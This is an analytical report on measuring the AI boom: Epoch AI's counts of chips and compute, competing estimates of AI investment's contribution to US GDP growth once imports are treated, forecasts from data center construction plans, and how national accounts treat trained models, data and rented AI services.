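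Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The sum is within about 2% of Huang's total, but the model has too small a share of Blackwells, which are faster, so its estimate of total computing speed is about 7% too low. The estimate is still accurate enough for tracking growth.

Even adding up the high end for every Blackwell model in every quarter gives 2.97 million, slightly below Huang's figure, so the model's ranges for this generation were too narrow. The close result for Hopper isn't a fully independent check on the model, because Huang's statement was one of the reasons for raising the assumed Hopper prices.

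In January 2026, Epoch AI's sales data included about 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, with a note that described the modelers as "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. But in February, Amazon said that it had just over 1.4 million.

The original estimate relied heavily on two large data centers that Amazon built mainly for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that they held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, which is compatible with Amazon's total. The estimate went wrong in guessing what fraction of all Trainium2 chips were at these two sites. A later version of the calculation, using the same evidence, puts the total at 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Satellite images can be very useful for estimating how many chips are at a known site, but much less so for the rest of a company's chips.

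The mistake made little difference to the world figures. The extra 1.1 million chips amounted to about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, and including them would raise the five hyperscalers' share only from 71% to about 72%. An error of that size would matter a lot in the figures for Amazon or Anthropic alone.

Satellite images can also show when a site opened, which companies often leave vague. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatt of computing capacity at the end of March 2026 but gave no figure for the end of 2025. A model based on satellite images indicated that SpaceX's second large data center had only its first 110,000 chips in January, so Epoch AI assumes that most of the next 110,000 came later.

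Spending provides a check on the power figures. OpenAI's reported cloud bill for 2025, divided by typical rental prices, implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% below the estimate from power. For 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the power method's 384,000. The spending method involves inferring a year-end level from annual totals, which is difficult when spending more than doubles in a year. The power estimate is also uncertain, because OpenAI's reported gigawatts may include cooling and other building needs. The model assigns this a 10% chance, and if it is the case, OpenAI's computing capacity could be 10% to 40% lower.

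Total electricity use would in principle be a better test of the world count, but data centers also use electricity for ordinary servers, storage and cooling. The chips in the January dataset need more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips.

Official surveys don't yet close this gap. European Union rules adopted in 2024 require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on their energy and water use, their use of renewable power and waste heat, and their server and storage capacity. Operators don't have to report how many AI chips they run. The rules also make only national and EU totals public, so researchers can't compare a site's electricity use with an estimate of its chips. Asking for the number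 and type of AI chips would make the survey far more useful for this purpose.

### Training, serving and the unnamed owners

The count can't separate training from serving users, because developers use the same chips for both. Epoch AI says that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to serving users, but this estimate comes from reported spending, not the chip data. The count also treats a chip that a developer has rented as fully used, even when it is idle.

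These gaps may not matter much for judging which of the biggest developers can train the largest models. Meta used 32,000 H100s for the largest training run it disclosed in 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers in the table, had the equivalent of about 19 times as many, and no plausible error in the count would bring its total below 32,000.

The companies outside the table are a bigger problem. Epoch AI can't assign roughly a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips to any named owner. That is more than 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 100 clusters the size of the one Meta used. Much of it belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, some of them building for governments outside the United States. Most of these owners probably couldn't train a frontier model, but the count doesn't show which ones could, or who their customers are.

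## How much AI investment added to US economic growth

A central bank wants to know how much of its country's growth depends on the AI boom. Economists using the same official data have calculated that AI investment accounts for nearly all of recent US growth, about a third of it, or almost none.

The best-known figure is from Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, who calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, while making up only 4% of GDP (reported in Lichtenberg 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). The economy was growing at about 1.6% a year by the official figures of the time, so these two categories contributed roughly 1.5 percentage points and everything else about 0.1.

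Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) got a much smaller figure by subtracting imports. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, they started from the same category of investment and found that it added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.6 in the second. The average, 0.45 points, is a little under 30% of growth in that half-year, the same period Furman used. For the first three quarters together, they put the share at about 20%, although their rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15%.

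*AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026) cites a St. Louis Fed study which found that AI investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth over the same three quarters. This is more than twice the Bank of Italy average, most likely because the St. Louis Fed study did not subtract imports.

### Why imports cancel out

GDP measures what a country produces, but statisticians usually calculate it by adding up what people buy: consumption, investment, government spending and exports. Some of what people buy is made abroad, so statisticians then subtract imports.

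Suppose a US company buys a $10 million server from a factory in Mexico. Investment and imports each rise by $10 million, and GDP stays the same, as it would have if the company had bought nothing. If a factory in Texas had made the server, GDP would have risen by $10 million. Subtracting the import only removes a purchase that the investment figure included, and doesn't mean that American factories produced less.

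If US companies had imported fewer servers, they would also have invested less, so the amount that imports subtract from growth is not the amount of growth the country lost. Economists and journalists often call this subtraction a "drag" on growth, which makes it easy to misread. A Chinese news report by 牛 (2026), *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, describes the drag in the third quarter of 2026 as growth that the United States gave up for its AI boom. Imports took about 2.6 points off growth that quarter, and the economy grew at 4.3%, but it would not have grown at 6.9% if imports had stayed flat.

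An economist who subtracts computer imports from computer investment while companies are stocking up will get too low a figure for AI's contribution to growth, and probably too high a figure later. By the first official figures, imports took 4.66 points off growth in the first quarter of 2025, and their fall added 5.18 points in the second, according to CEPR (2025), a Washington research institute. Inventories moved the other way, adding 2.59 points and then subtracting 3.17, because companies had stored many of the imported goods. The 0.3 and 0.6 points that Carpinelli and colleagues found may partly reflect this stockpiling, since computer imports grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter and 47% in the second.

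Subtracting imports can also remove too much. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, so part of what an American company pays for a server from Mexico comes back as Nvidia's profit. The national accounts should record that as an export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of it. If so, they understate what the United States produces.

### Four answers for one quarter

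Estimates of how much AI investment added to US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 range from about zero to 1.34 percentage points. The highest is from FocusEconomics' *U.S. Tech Investment*, which combines hardware and software and does not subtract imports. In a Federal Reserve note, Soto and colleagues count software, computers, data center buildings and power facilities. They estimated 0.73 points after subtracting 0.45 for net imports of computers and parts, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. The lowest is from the Econbrowser blog post *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026), which compares investment in information processing equipment and software with imports of computers and semiconductors. The two roughly canceled out, except in the second quarter.

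| Estimate for the first quarter of 2026 | Imports subtracted | Contribution, percentage points | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FocusEconomics | None | 1.34 | 67% |
| Soto and colleagues, before imports | None | 1.18 | 56% |
| Soto and colleagues, after imports | Part of computers and parts | 0.73 | 35% |
| Econbrowser | All computers and semiconductors | About 0 | About 0% |

The first two estimates differ by only 0.16 points, probably because FocusEconomics includes more kinds of hardware. The treatment of imports makes a much bigger difference. Econbrowser subtracts all imported semiconductors, even those that American factories put into cars and appliances. Soto and colleagues subtract none, not even those that go into AI servers assembled in the United States. The right figure for this quarter is probably between the Econbrowser and Soto estimates.

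Reporting any of these estimates as a share of growth can be very misleading. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI spending contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth in the last quarter of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.14 points after. BEA now puts growth in that quarter at 0.2%, so 0.14 points would be about 70% of it. In the next quarter, AI contributed five times as much, but its share of growth was half as large. The contribution in percentage points is a better guide, preferably averaged over several quarters.

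Comparing a whole year with the year before also smooths out the swings. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026), an analysis for the bank ING, does this for the year to the second quarter of 2026. All information processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50% of growth. Leaving out equipment such as medical instruments and photocopiers reduced this to 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors reduced it to 36%.

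Knightley's final estimate is about a third. This may be a little high, because Knightley adjusted the imports for inflation using a price index for electronic components, which have become much more expensive. If the prices of complete servers rose less, the quantity of imports grew faster than Knightley assumes.

### What the official series contain

All of these estimates combine series that statisticians designed for other purposes.

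| Official series | AI spending it captures | Other spending it includes | AI spending it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | Servers and the AI chips inside them | Office laptops and printers | Networking equipment, and servers that companies assemble themselves |
| Software | Programs that run or use AI | Payroll, accounting and all other business software | Work that counts as research and development |
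| Data center construction | Buildings | Data centers for websites and ordinary storage | The servers inside |
| Power facilities | Power plants and lines for data centers | Electricity supply for everyone else | The data centers themselves |

Software is the biggest problem. In 2025, companies invested about three times as much in software as in computers, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, so a modest change in investment in ordinary business software can look like a change in AI investment. Soto and colleagues leave out communications equipment, which includes the networking gear that links AI chips but also equipment for mobile phone networks and broadcasting.

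Data center construction is the cleanest of the four series, but it is small. Spending on the buildings rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve working paper *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025). To estimate the value of the equipment inside, the paper extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment and treats everything above it as data center equipment. This method excludes routine purchases of office computers, but it would count extra laptops as AI if businesses replaced an unusual number of them.

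### How the Federal Reserve economists calculate a contribution

The formula that Soto and colleagues use is mostly one multiplication:

*contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × growth over the quarter × 4*

The growth rate is adjusted for inflation, and multiplying by 4 turns a quarterly figure into an annual rate. Suppose computer investment is 1% of GDP and grows by 10% in a quarter. Its contribution to GDP growth is 1% × 10% × 4, or 0.40 percentage points. The full formula has a second term because official annual growth rates are compounded. If GDP grew by 0.5% in the quarter, this term would add less than 0.001 points.

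Now suppose imports of computers and parts equal 0.8% of GDP and also grow by 10%. The same multiplication gives 0.32 points. But households buy some imported computers, and those never entered the investment figure, so Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the 0.32. They use the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If the country imports $60 billion of capital goods and $40 billion of consumer goods, the share is 60%, and the deduction is 0.19 points. That leaves a contribution of 0.21. (They treat exports the same way and add them back.)

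Subtracting all of the imports in this example would leave only 0.08 points, so the estimate depends heavily on the share subtracted. Soto and colleagues use the share of imported goods in general that businesses buy, but businesses probably buy a larger share of imported computers, especially now that so many are servers. If the share behind the estimate for early 2026 was around 60%, subtracting every imported computer would raise the deduction from 0.45 to 0.75 points and lower AI's contribution from 0.73 to 0.43 points.

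### Revisions

BEA also revises its official growth figures. In October 2026, it estimated that the economy had grown at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.3%. This 0.9-percentage-point revision is larger than Soto and colleagues' estimate of AI's entire contribution to growth in the first quarter.

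Part of the revision came from lower estimates of inflation rather than extra spending. Higher investment was one of the two main causes, and software accounted for much of that, mostly because of new price data, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). BEA uses a price index, called a deflator, to convert spending on software into a quantity. If spending rises by 3% and prices rise by 2%, the quantity grows by about 1%. If BEA later finds that prices rose by only 1%, its estimate of growth in the quantity rises to about 2%, even though spending is unchanged. BEA raised its estimate of growth in current dollars by 0.6 points, so about a third of the 0.9-point revision came from lower estimates of inflation.

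AI makes deflators harder to get right. Carollo and colleagues (Federal Reserve, November 2026) note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies are adding AI features. If customers are paying more for a better product, a price index that misses the improvement will overstate inflation and understate growth.

BEA's revision hardly changed AI's net contribution to growth, as measured by the strictest method. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that BEA raised its figures for both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, which still roughly offset each other.

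Revisions have also undermined the 92%. The first official figures put growth in the first half of 2025 at an annual rate of 1.2%, according to CEPR. When Furman did the calculation, BEA (2025) had just revised the accounts back to 2020, and the rate was about 1.6%. The latest figures, which Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts, imply about 2.0%. If computing equipment and software had contributed 1.5 points all along, their share of growth would have been about 120% by the first figures, 92% by the second and just over 70% now. (BEA has probably revised the 1.5 points as well.)

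President Trump called the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 "fake" and demanded an investigation. Wolfers replied in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two* (2026) that BEA had labeled the figure an "advance estimate" and that revisions to such estimates are routine. The third estimate is due on December 23, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised* (2026).

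### Forecasting from building plans

Official data also arrive too late to show where investment is heading. Brandsaas and colleagues tried to forecast it by adding up the values of individual projects in records from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks US building projects from the first plans onward. These values appear to include equipment as well as buildings.

The economists estimated from about 1,700 past data center projects that developers abandon 33% of plans and take 11 months on average to start building the rest. Larger projects take longer to build, and one worth $1 billion takes about 19 months. The model therefore gives a planned $1 billion data center a two-thirds chance of going ahead. If it does, the developer starts building after about 11 months and spends roughly $53 million a month until the data center is finished. The economists simulated all current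 projects this way 1,000 times, with a different random set of abandoned projects each time.

The simulated totals followed the official data closely up to 2025. This match is encouraging, but the test was not fully independent. The researchers constructed the official figure themselves by combining building costs with above-trend computer investment, and the Census Bureau draws its sample of construction projects from Dodge's records.

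Comparing the model's forecasts with later spending is a better test. Using plans recorded by September 2025, the model predicted investment at an annual rate of $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026, with 90% of simulations between about $240 billion and $450 billion. If new plans kept arriving at the same pace, it predicted $464 billion for the fourth quarter. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, found that spending above the same 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter, or roughly $440 billion a year. Furman includes communications equipment, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the forecast seems to have been good.

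The forecast for 2027 is much less certain, ranging from about $360 billion to $930 billion a year under three assumptions about how many new plans developers would make after September 2025.

| New plans, compared with 2024–2025 | Investment, end of 2026, billions of dollars | Investment, end of 2027, billions of dollars | Contribution to 2027 growth, before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
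| A quarter as many | 413 | 357 | −0.17 | −0.08 |
| The same | 464 | 612 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Twice as many | 526 | 921 | 1.21 | 0.53 |

Projects already on record largely determine investment until late 2026, because a plan takes about a year to reach construction. By the end of 2027, most of the variation comes from projects that nobody had planned when the economists made the forecast, so better data on existing projects would not narrow the range much. The low end of the range is still $357 billion because developers already had more than $1 trillion of plans waiting to start.

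In the low case, companies would spend $357 billion on data centers in 2027, down from $413 billion in 2026. Because growth depends on the change in investment, this decline would reduce growth that year. A finance ministry that looked only at the level of spending could miss the effect.

The model's biggest weakness is that it uses the history of small projects to predict what will happen to enormous ones. The average planned data center was worth $114 million in 2019–2022 and almost $2 billion in 2025. The economists could follow only 48 projects worth more than $250 million from the start of construction to the end. Abandonment rates have varied from about 20% to 45% a year, and a rate of 45% would reduce predicted investment by 18%. The simulated totals cluster around two values, depending on whether a few giant projects such as Stargate go ahead.

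Estimating how much AI investment added to GDP requires guessing how much of it was spent on imports. Brandsaas and colleagues assume that buildings make up 30% of the investment and are entirely domestic, and that 80% of the equipment comes from abroad, which makes 44% of the total domestic. Furman assumes that 25% is domestic and thinks the true share could be lower. So $100 billion of data center investment adds $44 billion to GDP under Brandsaas and colleagues' assumptions and $25 billion under Furman's. This disagreement is larger than the one about how much companies were spending.

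### What would have happened without the boom

None of these contributions measures how much smaller the economy would be without AI. As the newsletter Platypus Economics points out, the workers and money that went into data centers would have gone somewhere else. Furman made the same point about the 92% in 2025. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and growth in other industries might have made up about half of the loss. On that rough guess, growth without the boom would have been around 0.8% in the first half of 2025, rather than the 0.1% in the headlines.

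In November 2026, Furman estimated the effect of the AI investment boom using FRB/US, a model of the economy that the Federal Reserve uses for forecasting. Furman added the above-trend spending on data centers and their equipment since mid-2024, assumed 75% of it went on imports, and let the model's central bank raise interest rates in response. In the model, GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom, and the unemployment rate was about 0.1 percentage points lower.

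Furman's 0.3% is the total effect over more than two years, or less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. Soto and colleagues' 0.73 points is an annualized rate for a single quarter, equivalent to adding about 0.18% to GDP. Furman's estimate also excludes software, which the 0.73 points and the 92% both include. His estimate is therefore closer to theirs than it looks, though still lower.

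Other investment has been weak, which fits the idea that AI is displacing it. According to Furman, private investment excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–2024 to 16.1%. But AI can't be the only cause. Factory construction fell most, and Knightley links a decline in technology plant construction to the end of the boom that followed the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidized semiconductor factories.

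Share prices may matter as much as construction. When Furman includes the rise in AI stocks, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, the estimated effect on GDP doubles to 0.6%. Knightley estimates that extra spending out of household wealth equaled 0.44% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, but this assumes that AI caused every gain in households' financial assets since late 2022. If the construction boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, Furman's model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be a slowdown but not a recession, though Furman cautions that the result comes from only one model.

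AI can also add to GDP through the services it provides. Using data on production by industry, Carpinelli and colleagues found that technology industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, slightly more than their estimates based on investment, though those industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI. The economists also calculate that new data centers could soon add as much to GDP each year as they cost to build, because a rack of AI chips that costs $4.5 million to install rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year.

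That seems too optimistic. The rents are advertised prices, which large customers rarely pay, and many customers are businesses whose purchases don't count directly toward GDP. In mid-2026, for example, Amazon's cloud division was still earning far less from AI than Amazon was probably investing in it.

AI would have its largest effect on growth by making the rest of the economy more productive, which investment figures don't measure. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but they think most of the improvement began before generative AI was in wide use. They expect large and lasting effects eventually, but for now they find a clearer effect on prices, with demand from data centers making memory chips and other components expensive enough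 to raise overall inflation.

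## A trained AI model as an asset in national accounts

Frontier developers spend most of their money on making and running models. They expect each model to earn money for months or years, so economists would normally call the cost of making a model an investment. Developers' accounts show most of this cost as an operating expense, and official statistics capture only part of it, in categories that also include payroll software and drug research.

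### One budget under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion in a year. It pays $2 billion to the researchers and engineers who build its models. It rents $6 billion of computing, $4 billion of it for research and training and $2 billion to serve customers. It also pays $0.5 billion for a three-year license to a publisher's archive and $1.5 billion for servers.

| Item | Billions of dollars | Company accounts | National accounts, in principle |
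|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' and engineers' pay | 2.0 | Expense | Investment, as part of the model |
| Computing for research and training | 4.0 | Expense | Used up, but included in the model's value |
| Computing to serve customers | 2.0 | Expense | Used up |
| Three-year data license | 0.5 | Expense, spread over three years | Investment, as data or as part of the model |
| Servers | 1.5 | Capex | Investment, as equipment |
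| **Counted as investment** | | **1.5** | **8.0** |

US accounting rules generally require companies to expense research and development as they incur it, because its results are uncertain. Exceptions include some software in its later stages of development, and a contract that gives the developer control of particular servers may count as a lease. But a developer like this one would usually report capex of about $1.5 billion.

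National accountants ask whether the company has made something that it will use in production for more than a year. The developer sells access to its model but not the model itself, so the model has no sale price and accountants value it at what it cost to make. Spending on an asset that a company makes for its own use is called own-account investment. The rent for training is still intermediate consumption, but it also counts towards investment because it is part of the model's cost.

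If national accounts didn't count trained models as assets, some developers would appear to reduce GDP. A company's contribution to GDP is the value of what it produces minus the goods and services it uses up. If a developer sells $5 billion of subscriptions and uses up $6.5 billion of computing and data, its contribution is minus $1.5 billion. Counting the model as part of what it produced, valued at its cost of $6.5 billion, raises the contribution to $5 billion.

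Some of the money then appears in investment twice. If the developer's servers last six years, $0.25 billion of their cost wears away each year, and national accountants add that to the cost of the model, although they already counted the servers when the developer bought them. The same happens with rented chips. If half of the $4 billion rent covers wear on the cloud company's equipment, $2 billion of chips enter investment first as equipment and later as part of a model. (In the invented chain of payments at the start, the chips counted once because nobody in it treated the model as an asset.)

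This is correct in GDP, which is a gross measure and makes no deduction for machines wearing out. But adding the value of models to the capex of cloud companies would overstate the total spent on AI. Other overlaps would be errors in GDP too, such as counting the archive license both as a data asset and in the cost of the model, or counting the same researcher's pay under both software and research.

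In practice, statisticians use cruder methods than the table suggests. BEA values software that companies make for themselves by adding up its costs, and *Toward Economics Statistics On: Own-Account Data and Databases Assets* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) describes a similar method for data. BEA estimates the pay of the people involved and multiplies it by a factor for all other costs. The factor is a ten-year average from the data processing and computer programming industries.

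If BEA used a factor of 2 for the invented developer, it would value the model at $4 billion, twice the $2 billion of pay. The pay and the training compute together cost $6 billion. Frontier developers spend far more on computing per employee than ordinary software companies do, so a method based on pay will probably undervalue their models. For research, BEA uses a survey of what companies spend, according to Highfill and colleagues. That survey could capture the rent on computing if the developer reported its training runs as research.

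### Software, research and reorganization

Statisticians have been slow to accept intangible assets, meaning lasting assets without physical form. BEA began to count software as investment in the late 1990s and research and development in 2013. Before the software change, if a company spent $1 billion writing a program for its own use, the national accounts recorded none of it as investment.

In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel counted as investment anything that a business pays for now in order to earn more later, including design, brands, staff training and changes to how the business is organized. They estimated that US statistics for 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of this investment, and more than $3 trillion of assets that businesses had built up through it. Official statistics have since added research but still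 leave out most of the spending on organization.

That omission could matter a great deal for AI, because companies often have to change how they work before a new tool helps them much. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes the effect on productivity statistics. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year. The firm assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has also created a new way of working that may be worth $1 million. A year later, all 100 employees are back at their usual jobs and output is $11 million. Measured productivity rises by 22%, with no recorded investment to explain the increase.

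Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that including these hidden assets for computer hardware and software would make US productivity at the end of 2017 almost 16% higher than the official level. They inferred the size of the assets partly from share prices, so the method would overestimate hidden capital if investors were overpaying for technology companies.

In the early years, a technology that needs a lot of reorganization and one that doesn't work very well would look the same in the official figures. The J-curve is therefore a weak reason on its own not to worry that AI has done little for productivity so far, though it is sometimes offered as one.

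International estimates from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, show intangible investment growing by 5.5% a year after inflation between 2020 and 2025, compared with 3.2% for tangible investment (Channels Television, *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level*, 2026). WIPO expects AI's lasting effect to come mostly through software, data, research and corporate reorganization, even though the boom began with data centers and chips. If so, statistics that cover equipment well but reorganization poorly will become less complete as the boom matures.

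### How intangible assets distorted Ireland's GDP

Intangible assets are also easy to move between countries. In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office raised its estimate of the country's 2015 GDP growth from 7.8% to 26.3%. Jobs and wages had grown far more slowly.

The main cause was that a few multinational companies had moved intellectual property, and the income it earned, to Ireland. A company whose Irish subsidiary owns the rights to a product can pay a contractor to make it in Asia. If the product is then sold in Germany, the sale counts as an Irish export and the contractor's fee as an import. The fee may be a small part of the price, and most of the rest goes into Irish GDP, although very little of the work takes place in Ireland.

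The statistics office could not leave these sales out of GDP, because the international rules required it to include them. In 2017 it began to publish a second measure, modified gross national income. This measure excludes, among other things, the depreciation of intellectual property that companies have moved to Ireland. For 2016, modified gross national income was almost a third smaller than GDP.

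Ownership of a trained model would be at least as easy to move between countries as ownership of a patent. If an American developer sold the rights to its models to an Irish subsidiary, customers' payments could count as Irish output, while the researchers and data centers stayed in the United States. US GDP would be lower and Irish GDP higher, with no change in who could train the next model. Governments should therefore be wary of treating a country's recorded stock of AI assets as a measure of its ability to develop AI.

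### The 2025 international standard

Most countries compile their national accounts under the System of National Accounts, a common set of rules. The 2008 edition covers software and research but does not mention AI. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted a new edition in June 2025, according to the record of its resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). The target for countries to apply it is 2029–2030.

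The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a consultation draft of the chapter on digital products, classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately within that category. A robot or car with AI built in still counts as equipment. The draft also treats data as an asset if a company will use it in production for more than a year, and values at cost any data that a company collects for itself.

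For things that a company licenses or rents, the draft's rules depend on the contract.

| What the company pays for | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Long contract for a dedicated cloud server, with the user bearing the operating risk | The user's investment |
| Software license lasting more than a year | The user's investment |
| Copy of long-lived data, with general rights to use it for more than a year | The buyer's investment |
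| Limited right to consult a dataset for one purpose | A service that the buyer uses up |
| Cloud computing paid for by use | A service that the buyer uses up |

If $1 billion of the invented developer's computing came under the first kind of contract, the servers would count as the developer's investment instead of the cloud company's. The national total would stay the same if both companies were in the same country.

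Under a similar rule in the draft, a data center building counts as the tenant's if the tenant bears the operating risks. Meta has guaranteed much of the value of its Hyperion campus, so national accountants might well count the campus as Meta's investment, although Meta does not do so in its own accounts.

Of the remaining problems, the most awkward is probably how long a model lasts. The draft notes that AI software can improve with use, which may extend its life. But frontier developers often replace a model within a year, and an asset is supposed to last longer than that. One answer is that much of the code, data and know-how carries over to the next model, so the lasting asset is the whole line of models. That seems reasonable, but statisticians would still have to guess how much value is lost each time a developer retires a model. A $6 billion line of models would lose $2 billion in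 the first year if it lost a third of its value annually, and $4 billion if it lost two-thirds.

Valuing models at cost also means that if one developer spends $6 billion on a model and another spends $1 billion on one that is just as good, the first counts as six times as much investment. A deflator that adjusted for quality could correct some of this distortion, but statistical agencies do not have one for AI models.

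Training data is also hard to classify. Under the draft, statisticians should record its value separately from the model's, because a developer could use the same data again. The cost of a model may include a database that the developer made only to train it and can't reuse, but few outsiders could tell which databases those are. In a cover note to its *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts* (2024), the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts reported that the UN Statistical Commission had endorsed treating data as an asset but stressed the need to address "conceptual uncertainties".

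Most businesses that use a frontier model buy it as a service, but AI services got little attention. Only 13 respondents commented in the consultation on the chapter, and one comment was that the section on AI didn't mention AI services. According to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*, the proposed fix was to add "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about cloud computing.

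### Pay-per-use AI as rent on unrecorded capital

In the national accounts, a server that a bank buys counts as investment, but what it pays a developer for each question it puts to a model counts as spending on a service that is used up. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that a bank paying per question is in effect renting capital, because the model and the chips that run it do work in the bank's production just as its own server would, although somebody else owns them. The 2025 standard deals with long contracts and licenses but does not change the treatment of pay-per-use purchases, which is how most customers buy AI.

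The argument is about which industries appear to use AI. In a hypothetical economy with two sectors, one provides AI and the other pays it $5 billion a year to use its models.

| | Income from AI capital, as recorded | Corrected | Wages | Ratio of AI income to wages, as recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector that uses AI | 10 | 15 | 60 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Sector that provides AI | 20 | 15 | 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
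| **Total, billions of dollars** | **30** | **30** | **65** | **0.46** | **0.46** |

The correction moves the $5 billion from the providers to the users, because the capital earned it in the users' production. This makes AI look more important in the sector that uses it and less concentrated among the providers. The total hardly changes, because the two errors cancel out.

Economists use such ratios to judge whether AI is replacing workers. When AI gets cheaper, the income it earns should rise relative to wages if businesses can easily substitute it for labor, and fall if they can't. Since the official figures leave out the AI that businesses rent by use, Bontadini and colleagues expect estimates for the using sector to understate how readily AI replaces labor. They also expect productivity in that sector to look too low while spending on cloud AI is growing quickly. A labor ministry that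 relied on these figures could conclude that AI was confined to the technology industry when it had already spread well beyond it.

Airlines that lease planes for a month and builders that hire cranes also use capital that belongs to another industry, and economists have tolerated this for decades. The problem is more serious for AI because AI services have been growing much faster than crane hire, and a growing error distorts a trend much more than a stable one.

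The correction in the table is also too large. The $5 billion pays for the provider's electricity and support staff as well as its capital. If those cost $2 billion, the correction should move only $3 billion, and the corrected ratio for the using sector would be 0.22. Bontadini and colleagues accept that only part of cloud spending is rent on capital, but their formula moves all spending on AI services.

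Their claim that the national total barely changes has exceptions. If the providers have little competition, part of what they charge is profit from market power, and the official figures may overstate capital's share of national income. And when a French insurer pays an American developer, the capital is American and French GDP is correct, but French statistics will show little of the AI that French businesses use. Sakai, Josyula and Baer of the International Monetary Fund have written guidance on recording cloud services that cross borders. According to Bontadini and colleagues, the three concede that most statistical agencies can't tell where the computing takes place and recommend going by who paid whom.

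The total does change when a business uses rented AI to make something lasting. Suppose the insurer spends $10 million on cloud services to adapt a model to its own claims records, and uses the adapted model for three years. This spending is own-account investment, like the invented developer's training run. If statisticians miss it, they understate investment and GDP by $10 million. Bontadini and colleagues say the existing rules already allow statisticians to count such spending, but someone has to separate it from ordinary use of AI, and cloud bills usually don't show the difference.

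AI revenue is still small relative to a national economy. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide revenue from AI software and services at $72 billion in 2025, including $20 billion from selling access to models. Even if all $72 billion had been American, it would have been less than 0.3% of US GDP. But these figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's computing costs in the third quarter of 2026 imply revenue of about $17 billion in that quarter alone.

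Better records would help more than better theory. Developers and cloud companies know who their customers are, so they could report their AI sales by customer industry in a survey. Brookings suggests something similar, an index that would combine official surveys with providers' usage data to track AI by sector and region.

### What US data assets are worth

BEA has made the most progress on data. In March 2026, Santiago Calderón, an economist at the agency, published experimental estimates of what American organizations spend on collecting and organizing data for their own use. Estimated spending rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, when it was about 3% of GDP. The accumulated data was worth $1,966 billion in 2024, assuming data loses a third of its value each year.

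BEA estimates the share of each occupation's work that goes into making lasting data, relying mainly on the skills that employers list in online job advertisements. The share is 90% for data entry workers, 60% for database administrators, 40% for data scientists and 10% for software developers. BEA multiplies this share by the occupation's total pay and then by the factor for other costs. Again assuming a factor of 2, the calculation for 1,000 data scientists paid $150,000 each is $150 million × 40% × 2, or $120 million.

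BEA tries to avoid counting the same work twice. If 40% of an occupation's work goes into data but 20% of its members mainly do research, BEA lowers the 40% to 32%, because the research statistics already include those people. It makes a similar deduction for software.

The shares are rough because job advertisements list skills rather than hours, and because BEA rounds each share to the nearest 5% and treats anything below 10% as zero. An occupation whose workers spend 7% of their time on data therefore contributes nothing, however many people work in it. BEA also used judgment to choose which occupations to consider.

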